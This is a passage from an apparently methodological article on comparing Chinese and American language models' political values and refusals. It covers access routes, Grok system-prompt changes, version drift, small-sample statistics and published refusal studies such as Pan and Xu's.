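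The New York Times measured the effect of such edits by putting 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok's API under the system prompts that xAI had used at different times. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that one question asked whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016. Grok declined to choose under the prompt from May, but named the left under the one from 6 July, which called for "politically incorrect" answers.

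By 11 July, xAI's changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues such as abortion, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* reports that after Grok posted antisemitic messages in early July, a first update shifted its answers significantly to the left, and xAI reversed the shift within days.

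The Times also tested a business version of Grok that runs without these editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini, according to The Decoder. A researcher who used Grok to represent American models could therefore get different results from the public chatbot and the business version.

If the reporters used the same version of the model throughout, the prompts alone caused these shifts. The published accounts give the number of answers that moved but not how far they moved. Because the answers moved in both directions, an average over all 41 questions could also hide much of the change. The test also depends on an accurate record of past prompts, and Willison noticed that a passage xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts was missing from the company's published prompt history.

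### Which claims each route supports

| Route | Claim about a product | Claim about a model |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | Yes, for that app at that time and place | No |
| Developer's API | Yes, for the API but not the app | Only for answers that the filters have not blocked or replaced, under a known system prompt |
| Third party that runs the weights itself | Only for that host's service | Yes, if the host identifies the weights and discloses its settings |
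| Relay with an unknown provider | Only for the relay's own service | No |
| Local copy | No | Yes, for those exact weights, with that template and those decoding settings |

Results from a relay with an unknown provider therefore cannot support claims about the developer's product or its model. Tests of local copies have the opposite limitation from tests of apps. For example, the US government's tests of downloadable models can show how the weights behave, but not what users of the Chinese apps see.

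A study can estimate *H* for a model by putting the same questions to the same weights through two routes. Correcting an origin gap requires this estimate for models from both countries. It is difficult to get for American models such as GPT and Claude, because their developers do not release the weights. If a researcher compares local copies of Chinese models with American models behind an API, the gap still includes the effect of the American provider's filters. Open American models such as Llama and Phi-4 allow a fairer comparison, because the researcher can run both countries' models locally under the same system prompt.

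## Changes between model versions

The same question, asked in the same language and by the same route, may get a different answer a few months later because companies keep changing their models. These changes cause the error *V* in the formula for the observed score.

### Three kinds of version drift

- A new release under a new name. Alibaba followed Qwen3 with Qwen3.5, for example. The change is public, but readers may still apply a finding about one release to "Qwen" in general.
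- A silent change under the same name. The provider alters the model, its filters or its settings, or sends requests to a different model. Since 8 October 2026, Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's changelog records the switch, but the answers themselves give no sign of it.
- Retirement. The provider switches a model off, as Google did with Gemini 2.0 Flash on 1 June 2026. Nobody can then repeat a published test of it or try another wording.

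Drift can create an origin gap even if every company's models change in the same way. Suppose that scores rise by *r* points a year in both countries, and that the Chinese models in a study are on average *a* years newer. The mismatch then adds

*ΔV* = *r* × *a*

to the gap. With *r* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.5, it adds 0.3 points, enough to erase the gap of −0.3 in the first section's example. The same error arises if the researcher questions the two groups at different times and the hosted models change in between.

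Comparisons often mix models of different ages. Pan and Xu's, for instance, includes models from 2023 and 2025. Model size is a similar confound. *Large Means Left* (2025) found that larger models leaned further towards left-wing parties in a German voting test.

### The same test three times in 13 months

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) directly checked how long a test result lasts by running a test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 API calls in all. Models were asked to act as investors and decide whether to fund a startup, and with how much money. Within each comparison, the pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. The names signalled gender and one of six origins. Half the founders had attended Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and the rest had attended less prestigious universities in the same three countries.

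Of the four models in the first round, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available by the same route a year later. The requests in both rounds specified the version dated 14 April 2025 and used identical prompts. The results below are in standard deviations of the amounts invested, and positive figures mean larger investments.

| Effect on the investment by GPT-4.1 | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
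|---|---|---|---|
| Prestigious university | +0.47 | +0.37 | +0.38 |
| French name instead of a White American one | +0.30 | 0.00 | +0.07 |
| Chinese university instead of an American one | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British university instead of an American one | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

Taken together, the nine effects that Facchini measured changed by more than chance would explain (*p* = 0.005). But no single effect passed a stricter test that accounts for the small number of founder names. The 2025 records also lack the service's model label for each answer, so the 2025 model can be identified only from the program that sent the requests. The cause of the change remains unknown.

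The advantage that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gave to a prestigious university grew from 0.71 to 0.88 within five weeks, though the model's name stayed the same. Facchini repeated each model only once, so this could be a lasting change or an unusual run. GPT-5.6 Sol's advantage fell from 0.34 to 0.17 between September and October, but it had risen almost as much, from 0.27 to 0.42, between the two halves of the September run.

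The direction of the bias carried over to the successor models. Women and founders from prestigious universities both received more money in all 16 runs of the original pitch, across five companies. The size and form of the bias changed, however. DeepSeek-V3.1 funded founders from prestigious universities 7 percentage points more often than others, and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. For its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, these differences were 33 points and about €9,000. A researcher who looked only at the amounts would have concluded that the bias had shrunk.

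Facchini did not study national differences, but the figures show how a change of version can reverse an origin gap:

| Advantage of a prestigious university | September 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.24 (V3.1) | 0.77 (V4-Pro) |
| OpenAI | 0.47 (GPT-4.1) | 0.34 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Google | 0.42 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 0.41 (Gemini 3.7 Flash) |
| DeepSeek minus the American average | −0.2 | +0.4 |

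In 2025, the Chinese model, DeepSeek, favoured these founders less than the two American models did, but in 2026 it favoured them more. DeepSeek's new release produced this reversal, since comparing the 2026 American models with the 2025 DeepSeek model would still have given a negative gap, of about −0.1. The reversal depends partly on the unit, because in euros the advantage DeepSeek gave these founders was already somewhat above the American average in 2025 (about €31,000 against €25,000). In 2026, the new release raised it to more than three times the American average (€75,000 against €23,000).

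The audit measured bias in decisions about people, not national values, so it does not show how much a model's rating of divorce or loyalty would change in a year. It does give a reason to doubt that a model with a date in its name will keep behaving the same way. It also suggests that a tendency found in every company's models is more likely to persist across versions than the gap between two countries' models.

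### Silent changes within a month

Chatbot apps can change faster. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) questioned the French chatbot Mistral and four American configurations twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026. Each gave 40 actions by American presidents a score from −5 to +5 for long-term effect, and also scored the benefit of 15 hypothetical reforms.

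On 27 September, Mistral moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its app. The main visible change was a renamed option, but Mistral's scores became milder and its stated confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5. The distance between its scores for presidential actions and the average of the American configurations fell from 0.85 to 0.51 points, while the distance for the reforms stayed at 0.75. For presidential actions, a researcher who collected data only in the first half of the month would have found a French–American difference two-thirds larger than one who collected data only in the second half.

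On five days between 15 and 21 September, Claude Opus 5 gave many more scores of zero than usual and was less confident. It returned to normal on the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. The app, the model's description of itself and Anthropic's published system prompt showed no change, and Vasilyev does not know the cause. A study that questioned Opus 5 on one of those days would have found it unusually neutral.

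Without such a change, drift over the month was small. Answers from the same American configuration 25 days apart differed by 0.46 to 0.62 points, but two answers to an identical prompt on the same day already differed by 0.27 to 0.39. Waiting a day added 0.08 to 0.20, probably because Vasilyev reshuffled the list of actions daily. Different companies' chatbots differed by 0.67 to 0.88 points on the same day. Ordinary drift over a few weeks is therefore unlikely to explain a large gap, though a single change to a service can explain much of one.

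### ChatGPT's politics over time

Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes on several tasks, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). They also asked the same version twice, and its answers differed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in the other. Differences between versions have to exceed this ordinary variation to count as drift.

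*Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* (2024) gave both models the Political Compass Test. The economic scores were −6.59 for GPT-3.5 and −5.40 for GPT-4, and the social scores were −6.07 and −4.73. GPT-4 was thus 1.2 and 1.3 points closer to the centre, a difference the study calls negligible. Liu, Panwang and Gu (2025), in *“Turning right”?*, adapted the same test and ran it more than 3,000 times on several versions of ChatGPT. Euronews (2025) reported that the models remained on the libertarian left but shifted significantly to the right over time. According to PsyPost's *ChatGPT is shifting rightwards politically*, other possible causes of the shift are hard to isolate.

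The direction of the change is more credible than its size. When Röttger and colleagues reworded the opening question, GPT-3.5 moved by 1.7 points on the economic axis and 2.5 on the social axis, more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Under both wordings, all its economic scores were also at least three points to the right of the −6.59 in the 2024 study. Comparing one version's score from one study with the next version's score from another could therefore produce an apparent shift in either direction.

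Two later projects avoided that problem by asking fixed questions at regular intervals. In *Changing Tunes*, Nogueira and colleagues (2026) put 200 political questions to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic every week for 36 weeks. The answers generally stayed neutral, with a small drift to the right that often coincided with new releases, and the models hedged more over time. Hedging matters for comparisons of values because it can leave the question unanswered.

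Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, questioned 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. They separated questions whose answers might depend on the news from questions whose answers should stay the same. If answers to the second set change, the cause is probably the model or the service. They found gradual drift and sudden shifts, and could not match some of the shifts to any announced update.

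A new release can also change which users a model gives a political opinion to, and what that opinion is. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) ran the same political conversations with Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July, and found that the two releases differed in both respects.

### Fewer refusals from newer Qwen models

These series follow American models. Frank tested three generations of a Chinese model line, Alibaba's Qwen, on the 16 harsh questions in Chinese described earlier. The last column runs from 1 (neutral) to 5 (official talking points).

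| Model | Release | Refusals | State-aligned framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 (6.2%) | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 (25%) | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

Frank concludes that Alibaba's Qwen models have shifted from refusing questions to giving approved answers, though he calls the trend only suggestive. A researcher who counted refusals would have found the models more restrictive in 2025 than in 2024, and apparently unrestricted in 2026.

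The refusal counts are too small to establish a trend. If four refusals fell at random among the 32 answers of two models, all four would come from the same model about 10% of the time. The zero for Qwen3.5-9B is also uncertain, because the model judge marked two of its answers, both short stock statements, as resembling refusals. Counting them as refusals would raise its rate to 12.5%.

Model size is a weaker objection. The four models have between 4 and 9 billion parameters, and the two sizes of Qwen3.5 gave the same result. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B are close in size, so size probably does not explain the difference between them. These results do not show how Alibaba's much larger hosted models behave.

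The framing scores come from one model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and nobody has checked the perfect scores against human judgments. The same judge overcounted evasion, so it may also have scored some of these answers too high. The averages leave out refusals, so the score for Qwen3-8B covers fewer questions than the others. The scale also stops at 5, which leaves little room for a rise from 4.33. The figures show strongly state-aligned answers in all three generations of small Qwen models, but they are much weaker evidence that the framing has increased.

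In his wider screen, Frank measured how much more often a model censored 32 questions about China than matched questions about other places. The difference was −3 percentage points for the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 and between 10 and 20 points for V3.1. Each question counts for about 3 points, and he reached both models through a relay, so the change may not come from the weights. The screen included only one version of Moonshot's Kimi, so it cannot show how Kimi has changed.

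### How old the tested models are

Aksoy, Weber and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* that most studies of bias test one model version once. That version is often old by the time the results appear. Cen and colleagues published a study in September 2025 of models released before July 2024, at least 14 months earlier. Libovický's February 2026 study used Qwen2.5, and a September 2026 study by Debevc and colleagues used Qwen 3. Each Qwen family was about 17 months old when the study using it appeared.

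By contrast, the models Facchini tested in October 2026 included releases from July (GPT-5.6 Sol), August (DeepSeek V4 Pro) and September (Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Fable 5.1). Much of the literature therefore lags behind current models by one to two years, and studies of GPT-3.5 by more than three. Some recent work lags less, such as Messing's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro. But even a quick study can fall behind, since newer versions of both Claude models in Vasilyev's experiment appeared before it ended.

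### Pinned versions, saved answers and archived weights

Many providers offer pinned versions, which are model names with a date or number meant to refer to one fixed model. Pinning protects a study from ordinary upgrades, but not from every change to the service. Of the companies whose documents Facchini read, only Anthropic promises without restriction that the pinned model itself will stay the same, and its promise doesn't cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. For example, in July 2026 Anthropic brought back Claude Fable 5 with the same weights but a new safety filter.

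Providers also retire pinned versions. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down the GPT-4.1 version in the audit on 14 January 2027, giving three months' notice although its policy is to give six. No provider's stated notice period is as long as a year.

Researchers can record the model name they requested, the model label returned with each answer, the date and the settings. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* also treats the version and serving date as part of what it measures. Publishing the full answers with their dates lets others score them again after the model is no longer available, using a better judge or different rules for non-answers. But saved answers cannot show how the model would have answered if the prompt had been worded differently or written in another language.

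Repeating a fixed set of questions can reveal silent changes. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, describe a test that works in three steps:

1. Ask each question several times on two dates, and convert every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. Average the lists for each date and calculate how similar the two averages are.
3. Shuffle the answers to each question between the dates many times. If the real averages are less similar than nearly all the shuffled ones, the answers have probably changed.

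In 95% to 100% of trials, the test correctly identified whether Kröger and Barkett had altered the system prompt. They made these changes to simulate drift, so the test's accuracy on real drift is unknown. The test also cannot show whether a change moved the answers towards or away from a government's position.

Researchers need a model's weights to fully repeat a study with new questions. Anthropic has committed to preserve its models' weights for as long as the company exists, but outsiders cannot run private weights. Anyone can save a copy of open weights, so access does not end when a host drops the model. Together AI withdrew DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service that Facchini used in May 2026, but a researcher with suitable computers can still run it. An exact repeat also requires the original chat template, numerical precision and decoding settings.

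Many published comparisons of Chinese and American models are easier to recheck for the Chinese models. A researcher can rerun an old open-weight model from Alibaba or DeepSeek years later, but has only the saved answers of a retired GPT or Gemini model. Replacing the retired model with its successor would mean comparing Chinese and American models from different years. Including open-weight models from both countries at the start keeps at least part of the comparison repeatable.

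## Too few models and prompts to speak for a country

The errors described so far affect the scores of individual models. Even without them, a handful of models could still represent their country poorly. The Chinese models in a study may be stricter than the American ones only because of which models the researchers happened to choose.

### What counts as one observation

A study may collect thousands of answers from four Chinese models, but it has only four observations to support a claim about Chinese models in general. Asking more questions measures those four models more precisely, but it doesn't increase the number of models sampled.

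The right unit of analysis depends on the claim. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models 225 scenarios, each with a choice between two defensible actions, and repeated each scenario at least 30 times. At the lowest sampling temperature, a model's 30 answers to one scenario were almost identical. Counting all 6,750 of a model's answers as independent would therefore make the standard error about 5.5 times too small (the square root of 30), so the researchers treat the scenario as the unit. That works for a claim about a particular model, but for a claim about a country the unit is the model, because variation between runs of one model reflects chance in its output, not differences within a population (*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, 2025).

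The mistake is easy to miss because it shrinks the margin of error without changing the estimate, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out. When *Framing the Narrative* (2026) recalculated its margins to account for repeated questions and biographies, its large effects survived, but several small effects of race and age did not.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* tested eight models in English on 58 harmful political requests, on subjects such as election manipulation and press censorship. It matched these with 58 non-political requests of similar severity, on subjects such as hacking and harassment.

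| Model | Political requests refused | Non-political requests refused | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 94.8% | −34.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.7% | 100% | −10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.9% | 98.2% | −10.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20.7% | 84.2% | −63.5 |
| **American average** | 64.7% | 94.3% | −29.6 |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 96.6% | 100% | −3.4 |
| DeepSeek | 79.3% | 100% | −20.7 |
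| Qwen3.8 Max | 87.9% | 100% | −12.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.4% | 100% | −8.6 |
| **Chinese average** | 88.8% | 100% | −11.2 |

The Chinese models' refusal rate on the political requests was 24.1 percentage points higher than the American models'. Each country's models gave 4 × 58 = 232 answers to them. If all the answers were independent, the standard error of a refusal rate *p* would be √(*p*(1 − *p*)/232), which is 3.1 points for the American models and 2.1 for the Chinese ones.

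When the model is the unit of analysis, the standard error is instead the standard deviation of the four refusal rates divided by √4. The American models' rates range from 20.7% to 89.7%, so their standard error is 16.1 points, compared with 3.6 points for the Chinese models.

| Unit | Observations per country | Standard error of the gap | Gap divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 232 | 3.8 points | 6.4 |
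| Model | 4 | 16.5 points | 1.5 |

The same gap looks overwhelming in one row and could easily be chance in the other.

Survey statisticians describe this loss of information with the design effect, 1 + *ρ*(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of answers per model and *ρ* measures how alike one model's answers are, from 0 (no more alike than answers from different models) to 1 (identical). Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent answers. For *k* models, that number cannot exceed *k*/*ρ*, however many questions the researcher asks. In this example, *ρ* is roughly 0.45 for the American models, so their 232 answers are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and thousands more from the same models would add almost no information.

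Even individual models may not be independent observations, because models from one company share staff, data and training methods. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026) describes an experiment in which 18 models graded more than 6,000 programming assignments. Models from the same company tended to grade alike, though their "mini" versions did worse than the full-size ones. Evidence for such clustering is still narrow, but it suggests that several models from one company provide less information than the same number from different companies. The study by Haslett and colleagues includes ten American models from only four companies, and its standard errors of 0.001 are calculated as if each pairing of a human respondent with a model were a separate observation.

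### The randomization test

Ordinary significance tests are unreliable with so few models. According to Didenko and colleagues, tests meant to give false positives 5% of the time give them 8% to 12% of the time with 11 to 20 models. A randomization test avoids this problem by checking how unusual the real division into countries is among all the possible divisions. With four Chinese and four American models, it works as follows:

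1. Calculate the gap between the two groups.
2. Pick any four of the eight models, call them "Chinese", call the rest "American" and calculate the gap again. There are 8!/(4! × 4!) = 70 ways to do this, including the real one.
3. Count how many of the 70 gaps are at least as large as the real one, and divide by 70. The result is the *p*-value.

Since the real division is one of the 70, the smallest possible one-sided *p*-value is 1/70, about 0.014. If large gaps in either direction count, the minimum is 2/70, because swapping every label reverses the gap. The one-sided *p*-value falls below the usual threshold of 0.05 only if the real gap is among the three largest of the 70. Asking more questions does not change these limits.

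*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* applies this test to the more specific question of whether Chinese models are especially strict about politics or just stricter in general. The researchers subtracted each group's refusal rate for non-political requests from its rate for political ones, then compared the two differences. Both groups refused political requests less often, but the drop was smaller for the Chinese models (11.2 percentage points, compared with 29.6 for the other group). The interaction between origin and subject is therefore −11.2 − (−29.6) = 18.4 percentage points.

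The *p*-value was 0.243, meaning that 17 of the 70 divisions gave a difference at least as large as the observed one. This published figure probably counts differences in both directions, because by the refusal rates in the table, only about nine divisions give so large a difference in the same direction, a *p*-value of about 0.13. Chance is a plausible explanation with either *p*-value.

The researchers also changed which models they compared:

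| Models compared | Interaction (points) | Possible divisions | Smallest possible one-sided *p* | Reported *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese, four American | +18.4 | 70 | 0.014 | 0.243 |
| Without GPT-4o | +16.8 | 35 | 0.029 | 0.429 |
| Without GPT-4o and Gemini | −0.9 | 15 | 0.067 | 0.800 |
| With Qwen2.5-7B added as a Chinese model | +13.1 | 126 | 0.008 | 0.389 |

The interaction disappears without GPT-4o and Gemini because the other two American models, GPT-5.5 and Claude, treated the two kinds of request much as the Chinese models did. But −0.9 is not a better estimate, because leaving out the two most permissive American models is bound to shrink the gap. With only two American models left, no result could have reached the 0.05 threshold. Leaving out DeepSeek, the Chinese model with the largest drop, would instead raise the estimate to about 21.6. The estimate therefore depends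 heavily on whether one or two models are included.

The 18.4 points may also exaggerate how specific the difference is to politics. All four Chinese models refused every non-political request, so their refusal rate could not have exceeded the American average of 94.3% by more than 5.7 points. The gap could be much larger for political requests, so models that were more cautious about everything could also have produced a positive interaction. Non-political requests that the Chinese models sometimes granted would have made a better comparison.

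A test with eight models will miss many real differences, so a high *p*-value is not evidence that the countries' models are the same. Small samples are therefore as much a problem for studies that report no difference in values as for studies that report one.

### Eight prompts and 32 prompts

Too few prompts can mislead in a similar way. Frank screened 46 models from 28 developers through a relay, and 38 gave usable data. He compared each model's censorship rates on eight questions about China and eight matched ones about other places, then increased the number of each to 32.

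| Model | Gap with 8 prompts (points) | Gap with 32 prompts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | +88 | +9 |
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 version | +75 | −3 |
| MiniMax | +61 | 0 |
| ERNIE (Baidu) | −50 | +74 |

With eight prompts, a single changed answer moves the gap by 12.5 points. In the eight-prompt test, eight models seemed to censor questions about other places more than questions about China, but this pattern disappeared with 32 prompts. Frank concludes that most of the large early effects were noise.

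The choice of prompts probably does not explain all of ERNIE's change. A gap of −50 on eight question pairs means four more refusals on the non-Chinese side. If those eight pairs were among the 32, and ERNIE censored only the Chinese question in all 24 new pairs, its overall gap would be (24 − 4)/32, or +62.5, still below +74. Some answers to the original questions must therefore have changed, unless errors removed some of them from the count. The relay may have used a different version of the model or a different provider.

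With 32 prompts, four models had gaps above 20 points: ERNIE and Qwen3-8B at +74, Amazon's Nova at +38 and a model from the Chinese company Meituan at +21. Another four were between 10 and 20, and 29 were within 10 points of zero, including all the leading Western models. The remaining model, Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air, had a gap of −10.

The Chinese models differed so much that a study of four could have found a large gap or almost none, depending on which four it tested. ERNIE, Qwen3-8B, Meituan's model and DeepSeek-V3.1 have an average gap of about 46 points, while Kimi K2, MiniMax, the earlier DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-4.5-Air average −1. The screen therefore supports the claim that some Chinese models heavily censor questions about China, but not that Chinese models in general do. Nova's result shows that an American model can also have a large gap.

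A researcher with a fixed budget has to choose between more models and more prompts. If each model gets its own random selection of prompts, the standard error of the gap between two countries is

√(2*a*²/*M* + 2*b*²/(*MP*))

where *M* is the number of models per country, *P* is the number of prompts per model, *a* is the standard deviation of the models' true scores within a country and *b* is the standard deviation of a model's results from prompt to prompt. Extra prompts reduce only the second term. In an invented example where *a* is 10 points and *b* is 40, four models with 32 prompts each give a standard error of 8.7 points. Raising the number of prompts to 1,000 reduces it only to 7.1. Sixteen models with eight prompts each require no more answers than four with 32, and reduce it to 6.1.

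If all the models get the same eight prompts, as is usual, one odd prompt can shift a whole country's average. Psychologists have long known this problem as the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, which *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) applies to language models. An experimenter who compares a few nouns with a few verbs may find a difference that holds for those words but not for nouns and verbs in general. Similarly, eight questions about Tiananmen and Tibet may not show how a model treats Chinese politics as a whole.

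### Traits that travel with origin

A larger sample reduces the role of chance, but not the effect of traits that are more common in one country's models. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) compares Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok-3-mini, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 is the only Chinese model and also the one the study ranks as the largest, so any difference between it and the others could be due to its size, its origin or its developer. The study treats its analysis of size as descriptive because it has only four models.

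Openness is another such trait. Most of the Chinese models that Haslett and colleagues tested have open weights, but only two of the ten American models do, both from Meta. This difference can also lead researchers to access the two groups of models by different routes.

Separating a country's effect from its developers' effects is even harder, since each company usually belongs to one country. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) shows what it takes to separate developers from other influences. It estimates how much training compute, general technical progress and the developer each contribute to scores on a test of knowledge and reasoning, and its data include 122 models from the main developers alone. A similar analysis of values could separate developers from model size. But if it included a separate term for every company, a country term would have nothing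 left to explain. The country effect would just be the difference between the average Chinese company and the average American one, so its precision would depend on the number of companies.

Training on other models' outputs can make it harder to assign a model to one country. DeepSeek's distilled Llama models, for example, are American models that a Chinese company trained further on its own model's outputs. If Chinese companies train their models on answers from American ones, the models may give similar answers for that reason. The similarity would be real, but it would not show that companies in the two countries had arrived at the same values independently.

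Whether a trait is a confound again depends on the claim. A country could influence its models through its laws and through text in its language, so a researcher who removed those effects would remove part of what the claim is about. Model size and openness are different, because a company could change either one while staying in the same country.

### Matching and experiments within one model

One remedy is to match each Chinese model with an American one of similar size, age and openness, and to run both by the same route. The randomization test then swaps labels only within pairs. Four pairs allow 2⁴ = 16 possible divisions, so the smallest one-sided *p*-value is 1/16, or 0.0625, and a matched study needs at least five pairs to get below 0.05. The pairs should come from different companies where possible. Researchers can also publish every model's score and recalculate the gap leaving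 out one company at a time, to show whether one developer is responsible for it.

Researchers cannot match models on traits that companies keep secret, such as the size of GPT-5.5 or the contents of its training data. They can avoid this problem by changing the question while keeping the model the same. For example, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* also asks a model for the same political help in Chinese and foreign cities. The model's size, developer and openness stay the same, so they cannot by themselves cause a difference between its two answers.

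This design shows that a particular model treats China differently, but not why. It also still requires a reasonable number of models, because a claim that Chinese models show the difference more strongly than American ones compares countries, and each model's difference counts as only one observation.

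## Published comparisons of political refusals

Researchers most often report a difference between Chinese and foreign models in refusals. These studies count non-answers, so non-answers cannot bias their results the way they bias a survey average. The other errors can still create or hide a difference.

### Nine models and 145 questions

Pan and Xu wrote their questions in June 2023, all in the form "Please tell me about" a person, event, law or organisation. The subjects came from three sources: events that the Chinese government had censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports on China from 2015 to 2022, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that China had blocked one by one before it blocked the whole edition in 2015. Each model answered all 145 questions in random order in 100 separate conversations, except Baidu's Ernie Bot, which completed fewer. These are the refusal rates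 for questions in Chinese:

| Model | Origin | Year tested | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 2023 | 60.2% |
| DeepSeek | China | 2025 | 36.5% |
| Ernie Bot | China | 2023 | 32.0% |
| ChatGLM | China | 2023 | 9.9% |
| Llama 2 (uncensored version) | United States | 2023 | 2.8% |
| GPT-4 | United States | 2023 | 1.6% to 2.4% |
| Llama 2 | United States | 2023 | 1.3% |
| GPT-4o | United States | 2025 | 0% to 0.1% |
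| GPT-3.5 | United States | 2023 | 0% |

The Chinese models refused 34.7% of the time on average and the American ones 1.2%, a gap of about 33 percentage points. The mix of 2023 and 2025 models does not explain the gap, which is also about 33 points among the 2023 models alone and 36 points between DeepSeek and GPT-4o.

Pan and Xu used a crude rule to detect refusals. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a Chinese phrase such as "sorry", "I cannot" or "I do not know" and was no longer than 100 characters. The rule agreed with human and model judgments more than 90% of the time. If it misclassified 10% of the answers in each group, and every mistake widened the gap, it would add 20 points. That is less than 33 points, but it could account for ChatGLM's refusals. This bound assumes that the rule was equally accurate for both groups, and the paper gives only one overall figure.

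The rule probably undercounted non-answers. Asked about the dissident Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that no official information in China identified him as a democracy activist, and added that everyone should obey the law. The reply contains none of the listed phrases and is slightly over 100 characters long. Pan and Xu counted it as "completely inaccurate", a separate category that also includes invented facts, such as a claim that the Nobel Peace Prize winner Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% of the GPT models'. But BaiChuan, which refused most often, was no less accurate than GPT-4 by this measure. The scoring also agreed with human readers on only 83% of answers.

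### English questions and less sensitive subjects

To test whether Chinese training text might explain the refusals, Pan and Xu also asked every model except Ernie Bot the questions in English. Models refused more often in Chinese, but the difference between a model's two languages was much smaller than the difference between the Chinese and American groups, so language cannot account for most of the gap between the groups.

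The comparison may understate the effect of language, because the Chinese and English versions of a question do not always match. The Chinese text has "June Fourth incident" where the English has "1989 Tiananmen Square protests and massacre", and the official phrase "three years of difficulty" where the English has "Great Chinese Famine". If blunter wording provokes refusals, the English wording would have raised the English refusal rates and brought them closer to the Chinese ones. The gap between models of different origins on the Chinese questions is unaffected, since every model received the same text.

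Thirty of the 145 questions cover subjects that Pan and Xu considered less sensitive, including Xi Jinping, the Politburo, China's Charity Law and George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The Chinese models refused these questions much less often than the full set, and the gap between the two groups of models was far smaller. A model that was less capable, or more reluctant to answer anything, should have refused these questions about as often as the others. According to Pan and Xu, the Chinese models refused most often on subjects such as democratic movements and ethnic issues, and hardly ever on leaders and policies.

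This control has a weakness. Pan and Xu checked their choice of the 30 subjects by confirming that Baidu, a censored search engine, had information about them. Subjects that pass this check are also likely to be common in Chinese training text. A model that declined whenever it knew too little would produce the same pattern, although the refusals in English count against that explanation. Almost all the questions also concern China, so the study cannot show whether these models would refuse similar questions about protests in France.

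The randomization test indicates that the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Nine models can be divided into groups of four and five in 126 ways, and the actual division into Chinese and American models gives the largest gap, so *p* is 1/126, or 0.008. But the five American models come from only two companies, OpenAI and Meta. Treating each company as one observation leaves four Chinese and two American observations, which can be divided in 15 ways, and *p* rises to 1/15, or 0.067.

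When accessed through APIs, these Chinese models refused questions about Chinese politics far more often than the American ones. The results support only a narrower claim about Chinese models in general, since ChatGLM refused a sixth as often as BaiChuan. The apps may be stricter than the APIs. In manual tests, Pan and Xu found that Ernie Bot sometimes responded to a prompt by suggesting a change of subject and then erased the earlier conversation.

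The claim that Chinese regulation causes the gap remains unproven. ChatGLM's low refusal rate is consistent with it, because the tested version came out before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023. But this is one model, and Pan and Xu point out that its academic origins might also explain the difference. The regulator's public account of a 2025 enforcement campaign is more direct evidence of official influence. In it, the regulator credits two companies with blocking politically sensitive content more accurately and describes BaiChuan changing its data sources. Neither kind of evidence shows how many of the refusals in the table are due to the rules. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, a later paper, says Pan and Xu attribute the gap to regulatory compulsion, but they present regulation only as a possible factor.

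### Refusals and omissions about political figures

A model can also withhold information without refusing, for example by omitting a politician's war crimes from a description of him or her. In their study of political figures, Noels and colleagues call a refusal "hard censorship" and such an omission "soft censorship". They use both terms without implying that the developer intended the result.

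Nobody has a complete list of what a model ought to mention about each person, so they used agreement between models as a substitute:

1. A model judge read each description and decided whether it presented the person as having advanced or harmed each item on three lists: the United Nations' development goals, human rights and internationally prohibited crimes.
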